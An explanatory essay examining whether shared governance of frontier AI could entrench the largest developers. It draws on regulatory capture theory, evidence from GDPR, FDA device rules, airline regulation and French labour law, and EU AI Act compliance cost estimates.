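# Can Shared Governance of Advanced AI Avoid Entrenching the Largest Companies?

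## How could shared governance of AI end up protecting the largest companies?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model that led the field a year ago may not be one today. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and they usually base it on the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). European Union law sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*), while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

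Few companies train the most advanced AI models. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the leading edge. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counted five companies at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. Developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen are behind them, and many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters.

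Under multi-stakeholder governance, governments, companies, independent experts and civil society groups share the work of making rules. A legislature might require developers to test for dangerous abilities, a committee that includes company engineers might define an adequate test, and an outside auditor might check the results. Governments share the work partly because the companies know most about the technology, but doing so also lets the companies influence rules meant to restrain them.

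Shared governance could entrench established firms (incumbents), giving them a lasting advantage that comes from the rules rather than from better products. Compliance costs can do this when they are the same for every firm, because they then burden small firms most. Regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent towards the interests of the regulated industry or some of its firms, can also entrench incumbents. So can rigidity, in which rules tend to stay fixed while the technology and the market change.

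### What entry costs without any regulation

Even without regulation, a newcomer who wants to lead the field would have to spend tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Renting computing power at this scale is expensive too. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

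Following the leading AI companies costs far less than leading. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company that can learn from the leaders which ideas work might skip much of that exploration. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026, spent $141 million and $216 million on R&D computing over about a year. The evidence that skipped experiments explain the gap is mixed. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its total on final runs, a higher share than OpenAI's, as one would expect of a company that experiments less. Z.ai spent only 12.3%, which is close to OpenAI's share.

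The two entry prices are also diverging. The Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls about 13-fold a year.

Economists disagree about what this does to the market. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two firms could. High fixed costs and low running costs make this more likely. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found both in AI, along with scarce talent, data and computing power. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, but expected intense competition among less capable models.

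Goldstein and Salib argue that advanced AI is not a natural monopoly. Each further gain in capability multiplies the computation needed, and training methods keep improving, so a model as good as today's best will be cheap to build in six months. They also think user data matters less than it used to. Until late 2024, developers advanced mainly by training on more human-produced data, which favoured companies with many users. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments and learns from its successes. A newcomer can build these environments without a large user base. Goldstein and Salib also argue that a little market power can be useful because the prospect of profit encourages innovation.

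Customers' behaviour gives their view some support. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business AI use, up from 23% a year earlier. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* argues instead that the leading laboratories are building durable advantages from discounts on computing, accumulated know-how and products that improve with use.

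There is good evidence that companies can cheaply build models that trail the frontier. At the frontier, even Goldstein and Salib count only three or four firms. That concentration already exists, but regulation can make it last. Regulation could do more harm to competition from the followers, which holds down the leaders' prices.

### Fixed costs and the decision to enter

If a law required every developer to produce a safety assessment that costs €1 million, a company with €10 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on the assessment, while a company with €10 billion would spend 0.01%. The rule would burden the smaller company more because the costs of safety paperwork, testing systems and specialist staff do not grow in proportion to revenue.

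Revenue is only one yardstick, and for a company that trains large models it can mislead. A $1 million duty would add about 0.7% to MiniMax's yearly bill for research computing, and 0.0025% to Anthropic's computing bill at its current annual rate of about $40 billion. Neither company would abandon a model over that. The duty weighs most on small firms that spend little on training and that a loosely drawn rule covers anyway. (What developers actually spend on compliance is a separate question, and the real figures are less tidy than a round million.)

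Money paid to lawyers and testers is also only part of what a rule can cost. A simple condition shows the rest. A firm enters the market if

p × V > K + F + D

where p is the chance that regulators approve the model, V is what the model will earn if they do, K is the cost of building it, F is the compliance cost and D is the cost of delay. The following numbers are illustrative, in millions of euros, and do not describe any real company. Let K be 60, V be 62 and F be 0.8, and assume for the moment no delay. With approval certain, the firm expects 62 and spends 60.8, so entry pays, with 1.2 left over. Now let the chance of approval fall to 90%. The firm expects 0.9 × 62 = 55.8, still spends 60.8, and stays out.

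A small doubt about approval kept this firm out, not the compliance cost. A much smaller doubt would have been enough, since the firm breaks even at about a 98% chance of approval. Delay can also keep the firm out. If investors want a 10% yearly return on the 60 million, each month of waiting costs 0.5 million, and two and a half months use up the whole surplus. The model also loses value during the wait. According to Epoch AI estimates reported by the Hindustan Times, the cost of matching a new state-of-the-art result falls by about 66% a quarter at first.

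All this depends on the thin margin. If V rises to 100, the firm enters even at a 90% chance, because 90 still exceeds 60.8. But we would expect thin margins in a competitive market, and Goldstein and Salib describe a future AI industry with very thin ones. An incumbent with millions of customers may earn much more from the same model and can accept a risk that would stop an entrant. So the more competitive the market already is, the less regulatory uncertainty newcomers can bear.

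The condition also assumes that the firm spends all of K before it learns whether its model is approved, and that a refused model earns nothing. Neither assumption fully holds if the regulator gives an early opinion or lets a developer fix a fault and apply again. Clear rules can even help the entrant, because buyers may trust an unknown developer's model more once it has passed the same test as the leader's. If that trust raises V from 62 to 70, a 90% chance of approval gives an expected value of 63, and entry is profitable again.

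p may not be the same for everyone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, reports a concern that such rules concentrate development in large organisations. One mechanism it describes is large firms lobbying against smaller rivals.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

The standard account of why firms would lobby for regulation comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it, and disputes the assumption that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. Only the state can compel people, and an industry can profit from that power in four ways: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices.

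Stigler expected industries to prefer control over who can enter the market to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who then claim a share. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. The refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938.

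Voters put up with such arrangements because each loses little. Few people will study oil quotas to save a few dollars a year, while refiners have a strong incentive to organise, donate and lobby. But Stigler also saw limits on what the largest firms could get. Public procedures are slow and costly, and they let outsiders into the industry's affairs. Small firms also have more political influence than their market share would give them. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%. Small AI developers may therefore win concessions that the leading companies would rather they did not have.

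Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier lorries, and inferred that railways fought lorries only where the two competed. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay another explanation, that sparsely populated states have longer hauls and heavy lorries endanger fewer people there. They add that the theory fits poorly with the American deregulation of airlines, trucking and gas a few years later, and with the environmental and consumer laws that industry opposed. An essay in ProMarket (2021) concludes that capture theory is most useful for explaining what happens after regulation begins, and explains poorly why it begins. For AI, this means that a law can begin in real public concern, over industry's objections, and still come to favour the industry later.

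### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler wrote mostly about industries that act together, but a single leading firm can also gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, hoping to profit later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if no rival leaves, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the market price rises. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

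Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing one more unit by some amount, the market price rises by

that amount ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × s))

if the dominant firm keeps its output the same. Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when prices rise, and s measures how strongly the small firms expand when prices rise. The dominant firm gains whenever the price rises by more than its own average cost. Take a market share of 60%, an ε of 0.5 and an s of 1, again as an illustration. A rule that adds €9 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by €4, and the dominant firm profits from any rule that adds less than €4 to its own.

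Most AI safety duties are closer to fixed costs, which do not rise with each sale. *Raising rivals fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extends the theory of raising rivals' costs to fixed costs. A fixed cost gives a small firm no reason to charge more for the next unit, but it can lead the firm to leave the market or never enter, which Salop and Scheffman's framework also allows for.

### Capture that weakens rules and capture that blocks rivals

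A company's incentive to shape rules in its favour does not prove that it has done so. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists see capture wherever a regulated firm does well. They define capture as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the move.

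In 2023, OpenAI's leaders told Congress that AI developers should be licensed. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* cites observers who thought licensing would favour established companies. This shows that OpenAI sought licensing and had a plausible motive for doing so, but not that it wanted to shut out rivals, that a law changed as a result, or that licensing would harm the public.

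Capture can be exclusionary or lenient. Exclusionary capture makes rules costly for rivals, as in Stigler's airline example. Lenient capture, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive, weakens the rules or their enforcement for everyone. In their book's conclusion, they judge that lenient capture is now probably much more common, since most modern health, safety and environmental rules apply across industries and firms mainly want relief from them.

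AI specialists worry mostly about the lenient form too. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) drew on 17 expert interviews, in which the main fears were absent regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the capture of academic research in 10. None of these requires a bribe, and a regulator who depends on companies for technical knowledge, and who may later work for one, can come to share their view in good faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, regulators' lack of information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all three.

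Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They mapped 27 established patterns of influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can document what companies do to gain influence, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires showing what that influence changed.

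The two forms of capture call for opposite remedies. If incumbents have made rules that keep others out, the remedy is to remove those rules, as the United States did when it abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board. If companies have weakened the rules, removing more of them makes the problem worse. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Department of the Interior instead replaced the Minerals Management Service, which critics accused of deferring to oil companies. Neither diagnosis is certain. Carpenter and Moss regard the proof of capture at the Civil Aeronautics Board as incomplete, and a study in their book traces part of the minerals agency's pro-industry leaning to voters and legislators.

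An exemption for small AI developers lets competitors in if the leading companies have filled the rules with needless duties. But if the duties are sensible and an industry lobby has used small firms to represent it publicly, the same exemption leaves dangerous models unchecked. Whether to grant the exemption therefore depends on the duties themselves and on who pushed for what.

### Rules that outlive their purpose

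Rigid rules can protect incumbents even without lobbying. A rule written around the technology of its day keeps requiring the tests, staff and records that made sense then. Incumbents have already paid for these, but an entrant with a different method must buy them too. Some laws also exempt existing firms from new requirements, so only newcomers pay to comply. Carrigan and Coglianese note that such grandfather clauses always raise the relative cost of entry.

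The economist W. Kip Viscusi, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, saw something like this in American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, and Viscusi suggested that the cost of compliance now shielded them from newcomers. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia, legislative obstacles or public support could also have kept the rule in place. The cause hardly matters to new firms, which face the rule either way, but it matters to reformers, because a review date written into the law can overcome inertia but may only give a determined lobby another chance.

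AI is a hard case because its methods change so quickly. A government that made companies share training data around 2023 to open the market would have targeted the advantage that mattered then. If Goldstein and Salib are right about reinforcement learning, that advantage has since shrunk, and the sharing requirement would now be one more cost for new entrants.

### The case for regulating anyway

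None of this shows that governments should leave frontier AI alone. Vipra and Korinek give two reasons to act. Companies in a race may release models too early and spend too little on safety, and where only a few companies remain, customers cannot easily punish a bad one by leaving. They also concede that a dominant developer may take more care, because it bears more of the damage from its own accidents and has less reason to hurry.

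The R Street Institute, which is sceptical of detailed rules, replies that liability, reputation and competition already reward safety. Where government must act, the institute prefers clear liability standards to mandatory monitoring systems and compliance staff, because these requirements put a fixed cost on every firm. This argument is reasonable for harms that a court can trace to a developer and that the developer can afford to pay for, but it is weaker for disasters. A company worth €10 million cannot compensate for billions in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster.

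Some capture is tolerable. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 60. If capture wastes 25, the public still gains 15, which it would lose without the rule. If capture wastes 50, the rule leaves the public 10 worse off. Carpenter and Moss think strong capture is rare, but their cases are mostly American agencies with decades of courts, procedures and press scrutiny around them, which new AI regulators do not yet have.

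Lowering the burden on small firms also has a limit, because how much harm a model can do depends on its capabilities. A company with modest revenue can now build a model that would have been the most capable in the world months earlier.

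## Did regulation make other industries more concentrated?

In several industries that economists have studied, rules reduced the number of competitors or helped the largest ones gain market share. The harm depended on the kind of rule, and one set of French employment rules burdened large firms and helped small ones. Some effects faded within months.

Much of the recent evidence comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how firms may use personal data and applies to any firm that targets EU residents, wherever the firm is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

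### Privacy law and the companies behind websites

Most websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, host files and count visitors. These vendors often receive data about the visitors, so the GDPR gave websites a reason to drop some vendors. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) measured which vendors websites dropped. Throughout 2018, the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them look like a French user, and recorded the vendors each site contacted.

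Just before the law took effect, the average website used 14.5 vendors. A week afterwards it used 12.4, about 15% fewer, and most of the drop came within a few days of the deadline. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration as the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market. It runs from almost 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Across all vendors the HHI rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. Both numbers are very low because the calculation combines every kind of vendor into one market and because a website can use many vendors at once. In some narrower categories, such as audience measurement, the HHI was already above 4,000 before the law.

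Johnson and colleagues measured concentration again 27 weeks after the deadline, when much of the change had disappeared:

| Vendor category | Change in HHI after 1 week | Change in HHI after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | +4.9% | +56.5% |

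Google and Facebook account for the early rise in concentration. Among all other vendors, concentration fell by 6%. When a website that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The share of websites using Google's platform still fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, but its rivals lost proportionally more.

Concentration probably rose because websites chose the big vendors. Many economists had expected a different cause: under the GDPR, websites should ask visitors for consent and list the vendors that will receive their data, and visitors might agree more readily to a familiar name. But concentration rose by the same 25 points on websites with and without consent tools. The websites may have thought the big vendors' products were better, or that a large vendor was less likely to get them into legal trouble. The study cannot separate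 these motives. Either way, a rule can favour the largest suppliers through their customers' choices, even if compliance costs the suppliers nothing.

The reason the effect faded is less clear. The study had no control group, because the law also reached foreign websites with European visitors, and some websites treated all their visitors alike. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the law, so part of the recovery may be ordinary growth. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have learned that they could bring their old vendors back. If so, stricter enforcement might have made the effect last longer. Concentration did persist in advertising, the category that regulators had criticised most.

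### Privacy law and mobile apps

The GDPR may have done more harm to the developers of mobile apps, many of whom are very small. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and developers then launched 47.2% fewer new ones. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

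Users barely noticed the apps that disappeared, which together had about 3.3% of the market. The apps that developers never launched may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as steeply as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers largely could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law's higher costs kept out future successes along with failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users lose about a third of the benefit they would otherwise get from apps.

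The evidence on disappearing apps is weak. In a University of Oxford (2022) critique, computer scientists Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns point out that Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in a single day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the months after the law, roughly the same proportion as before. Janßen and colleagues judged that Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the exits, but did not account for this purge.

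Janßen and colleagues found that 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year after the law, while the rate in six distant countries, including Japan and India, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. They attribute the similarity to the law's worldwide reach, but it fits the critics' explanation, a worldwide purge by Google, equally well.

Janßen and colleagues' finding about new apps is stronger, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. However, launches began to fall before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues believe, but the app market may also have been maturing. The GDPR probably reduced launches, though perhaps by less than half. A count of apps also doesn't show whether the largest developers gained.

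### Medical devices and the price of approval

Unlike app developers, American makers of medical devices often need a regulator's permission to launch a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts device types into three classes by risk, with Class III the highest. The maker of a Class III device must win approval with clinical evidence. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities.

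*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 firms, most of them at an early stage, in which approval cost an average of $75 million for a Class III medical device and $24 million for a Class II device, with a ten-month delay for Class II. Rogers then studied what happened when the FDA moved types of device into a less strictly regulated class between 1980 and 2015, comparing them with similar types that stayed where they were or moved later. These control groups make the design better than those of the GDPR studies. Firms also found it hard to predict when the FDA would act (reclassifying soft contact lenses took nearly a decade), so they are unlikely to have planned around the change.

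When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, entry by firms that had never submitted a device before rose by 600%, and entry by established device makers rose about fivefold. When it moved devices from Class II to Class I, entry by new firms rose by 72% and entry by established makers did not change. So the heavier Class III approval process deterred both groups, while the lighter Class II process deterred only new firms. After the move to Class I, prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%.

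Entry rose when the FDA relaxed its review of these devices. This is some evidence against the argument that strict approval helps newcomers because buyers trust a product that has passed it. If that trust had outweighed the cost of approval for these devices, entry should have fallen. However, buyers may already have known such established products well enough to do without the FDA's assurance.

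Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, gives reasons for caution in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. The large percentages start from small numbers. By Fiedler's summary, firms had been introducing about 0.5 new devices a year for each type that moved from Class III to Class II. The move added 2.3 a year for each type, of which roughly 30%, or less than one device, came from new entrants. Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices, since the FDA chose to relax its rules for devices that were unlike the rest of the class.

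The safety results are less certain than the results on entry. Rogers finds no significant rise in serious adverse events after devices moved to Class II, and a fall after devices moved to Class I. One explanation is that makers who lose the FDA's clearance also lose a defence against injury lawsuits, so they have more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which cannot escape large damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. But Fiedler notes that the FDA's database of adverse events began to include more kinds of report between 1991 and 1996, around the time that many devices moved to Class I. That makes comparisons between the years before and after much less reliable.

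Rogers also finds that relaxing approval requirements for a mature type of device lowers the cost of entry without making the device less safe. Relaxing them earlier, before anyone knows how the device tends to fail, can encourage innovation but raise the risk.

### Airlines that nobody could join

Regulation concentrates an industry most directly when the regulator can turn newcomers away. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, had this power over the trunk airlines, which ran scheduled national and international flights. There were 16 of them in 1938, when Congress brought them under regulation (FindLaw 1998). The Board let these airlines keep their existing routes, then refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service before the mid-1970s, which supports Stigler's claim that it had admitted no new trunk line.

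According to FindLaw, the government thought the young airline industry needed protection and subsidies while railways still carried much of the country's passengers and freight. The protection remained after the industry had matured. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* recounts that Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 after the Civil Aeronautics Board proposed guidelines that would have ended cheap transatlantic charter fares. In response, the Board set up a committee to review its own rules, and the committee recommended deregulation. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978.

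It is clear without statistics why no new trunk airline appeared under the Civil Aeronautics Board, but the case is extreme. The Board could keep out an airline even if its aircraft were perfectly safe, and a safety law need not give a regulator that power. The danger for AI would come from an approval body that began to consider whether the market had room for another developer.

### Do mid-sized firms pay the most?

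In American data, the smallest firms do not spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance, as they would if it were mainly a fixed cost. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of each firm's wage bill spent on work required by regulation. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by their narrowest measure and 3.33% by their broadest, which includes tax work.

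The share of wages spent on compliance is highest in firms with about 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of their wages on compliance, firms with 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. The pattern also holds among firms in the same industry and state, though it is weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

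Below 500 employees, the share spent on compliance rises with size, at least partly because many American rules exempt small firms or set lighter requirements for them. Above 500, firms can afford specialists who do the work more efficiently. The proportion of compliance work that specialists do almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. A test found no evidence that small firms spend less because inspectors leave them alone.

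Among existing firms, then, mid-sized ones bear the heaviest burden by this measure. The measure leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, which matters most to a newcomer. It also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys, these payments average only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm with ten employees probably relies on outside help much more than a bank does. The true cost to very small firms is therefore likely to be higher than the study's estimate.

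Older studies of particular rules are less encouraging for small firms. Trebbi and colleagues cite research that found air quality rules sharply reduced the opening of new plants in New York State in the 1980s, and that FDA regulation badly hurt small drug companies.

### Rules that left newcomers alone or helped them

Exemptions can give small firms an advantage. In France, many employment laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and some firms stay below that threshold to avoid them. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this behaviour in data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the cost of the laws is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

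Even a 2.3% cost can discourage a firm from growing if it starts all at once. Suppose each worker costs €40,000 a year in wages and the 2.3% applies to the whole wage bill once the firm has 50 workers. Hiring the fiftieth worker then adds €40,000 in wages and €46,000 in compliance costs a year. A firm that would otherwise do best with 52 workers may well stop at 49, while one that would do best with 500 will pay the compliance costs and keep growing.

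In an earlier version of the paper, Garicano and colleagues concluded that small firms gained the most from the French laws, while workers lost the most, followed by large firms. The cost to the economy was below 1% of GDP if wages could fall to offset the rules, and above 5% if they could not. The laws therefore hurt the largest companies instead of protecting them, but they also kept productive firms too small.

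American exemptions involve the same trade-off. According to a Fortune article (2024) on the compliance research, exempting small businesses helps them enter a market but makes it harder for them to expand later. Such a rule benefits a newcomer that wants to stay small, but one that hopes to challenge the leader may face the full cost of compliance just as it starts to succeed.

Regulation can also create demand for new products. The number of privacy compliance vendors that the average website used more than doubled in the six months after the GDPR, though from only about 0.02 per site. That market became much more concentrated as it grew. Elsewhere the law seems to have made little difference. Johnson and colleagues cite a study that found no effect on how the internet's networks connect with one another.

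Newcomers gained modestly in these cases. The French exemption helped small firms by sparing them the rules, and the privacy vendors gained because other companies had to comply. These cases don't show that newcomers benefit from having to comply themselves.

### Which firms ask for regulation?

In 2009, the US Congress debated a bill to let the FDA regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported it, while smaller rivals such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand.

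Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) report the same pattern in other industries in *Lobbying for Regulations*. They used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter or looser rules. Searching for words like "support" would not have worked, because a firm might support a resolution that would cancel a rule. Their method agreed with human judgement 86–87% of the time. According to their summary, a firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than a firm at the 25th. The gap was wider in concentrated industries, and in industries where compliance is mostly a fixed cost.

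In one model, large firms can gain from a rule that adds the same fixed cost to every firm. The cost drives the least profitable firms out, and the survivors pick up their customers. Large firms can earn more from those customers than they spend on compliance. If the rule instead raises the cost of each unit, as a cigarette tax does, no firm in the model lobbies for it. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm could profit from higher unit costs, but only because the rule raised its rivals' costs by more than its own.

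Large firms might support regulation for other reasons, such as to protect their reputation or advertise the quality of their products. Macedoni and Weinberger tested several of these explanations, and the link between firm size and support for regulation remained. They also found that more small firms closed when regulation of an industry increased, and that heavily regulated industries tended to become more concentrated. They say this does not prove that regulation was the cause.

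Macedoni and Weinberger also matched the lobbying reports only with financial data on publicly traded companies, so even their smaller firms are substantial businesses, and start-ups are missing. A ProMarket article on different research reports no positive correlation between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying spending is, which is a reason to be cautious about the idea that concentrated industries dominate politics.

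It is not unusual for companies to support regulation. *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, an investment newsletter article by klementoninvesting, reports that about two-thirds of the lobbying reports that Macedoni and Weinberger could classify favoured regulation, though firms may be more willing to write down what they support than what they oppose. When a leading AI company asks for rules, it is behaving much as large firms in other industries do.

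Macedoni and Weinberger also found that, among firms of similar size, those with heavy debts and specialised equipment tend to oppose regulation because they find it harder to adapt. Frontier developers spend heavily on computing, but they can use the same chips to train a different model. This makes them more like the flexible firms in the study, which were more willing to support regulation.

### What carries over to frontier AI

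Most of these rules covered thousands of firms, but frontier AI laws cover a handful, so one company's departure can change measured concentration sharply. Five companies with equal market shares have an HHI of 2,000. If one leaves and the others divide its customers equally, the HHI rises to 2,500. That increase is 20 times as large as the one the GDPR caused among website vendors. The HHI would not show whether the law, a failed training run or an investor's loss of confidence caused the departure. Evidence about frontier rules will have to come from what companies spend, which models they delay and why investors turn companies down.

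Trebbi and colleagues measured compliance costs that are mostly wages, and they ranked firms by number of employees. A frontier developer may employ few people for its size and spend most of its money on computing, so its position on their curve of compliance costs by firm size would mean little. The cost of getting a medical device approved is a better guide to the burden a heavy rule might impose. A $75 million approval would equal more than half of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing, but only about 0.2% of Anthropic's yearly spending on computing. A frontier rule that requires only documents and tests would probably cost much less, but one that requires lengthy trials before release might cost that much.

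The GDPR's effect on website vendors may carry over to AI more directly, since it did not depend on the vendors' budgets. Thousands of businesses choose between AI suppliers, and many now use cheap open-weight models. If the law makes those businesses responsible for their supplier's compliance, cautious ones may move to the best-known companies, as websites did in 2018. This would hurt the followers most, and they could lose customers even if they are exempt from every duty.

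The French experience applies only partly to AI. A developer can stay below a computing threshold, as a French firm can stay at 49 employees, and a company that sells less capable models may well do so. But a company that wants to lead the field would have to give up the capability it hopes to sell. The cost of crossing the threshold therefore matters most to companies that are close to catching up with the leaders.

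Each newcomer lost to the app market was one of hundreds of thousands, so Janßen and colleagues could estimate from the others what users had missed. In frontier AI, one unusual entrant can change the prices that everyone else charges, and if a rule keeps it out, there will be no similar firms from which to estimate the loss. That is a reason to keep duties light for newcomers, but the medical device evidence is a reason not to. The devices that Rogers studied had all been on the market since before 1997, so their makers had years to learn how they failed before the FDA relaxed its rules. A frontier model may lead for only a few months before a more capable one replaces it, which gives regulators and developers much less time to find its faults.

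## What does it cost a developer to follow frontier AI rules?

Published estimates of a frontier developer's compliance costs range from about $50,000 a year to $1.5 million per model. All of them are forecasts made before the rules applied, and developers rarely publish what they actually spend. But the forecasts show which costs grow with the size of a model and which stay fixed, and that matters more for competition than the exact total.

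### The European estimate of 2023

The most detailed forecast dates from the last weeks of negotiation over the EU's AI Act. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced Article 28b, a set of duties that the European Parliament had proposed for developers of general-purpose models. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, chose this text because it was the strictest on the table. The negotiators later agreed on different rules, so the figures are now history. They come to the following for three sizes of model:

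| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

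The cost of internal evaluation is mostly salaries. The analysts assumed five extra full-time staff for three months: three operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two researchers on €424,906, the highest salary they found in a job advertisement for this kind of work. They assumed that each tenfold increase in computation makes the work take a third longer, so evaluating a 10^26 model would take the team more than five months.

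For external evaluation, they assumed an outside expert who works ten days a month at $3,000 a day, a €30,000 fee for support, and one and a half of the developer's own staff to help. A one-month evaluation then costs about €92,000. They expected one in ten models at 10^24 FLOP to fail and need a second evaluation, which raises the average to €101,000. At 10^26 FLOP they assumed a three-month evaluation and a 90% chance of failing the first time. (What outside auditors charge in practice is another matter.)

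The €360,000 for documentation and quality management comes from a 2021 European Commission study of other AI systems. It is the same for every model, so it makes up 44% of the smallest model's compliance cost but only 25% of the largest's.

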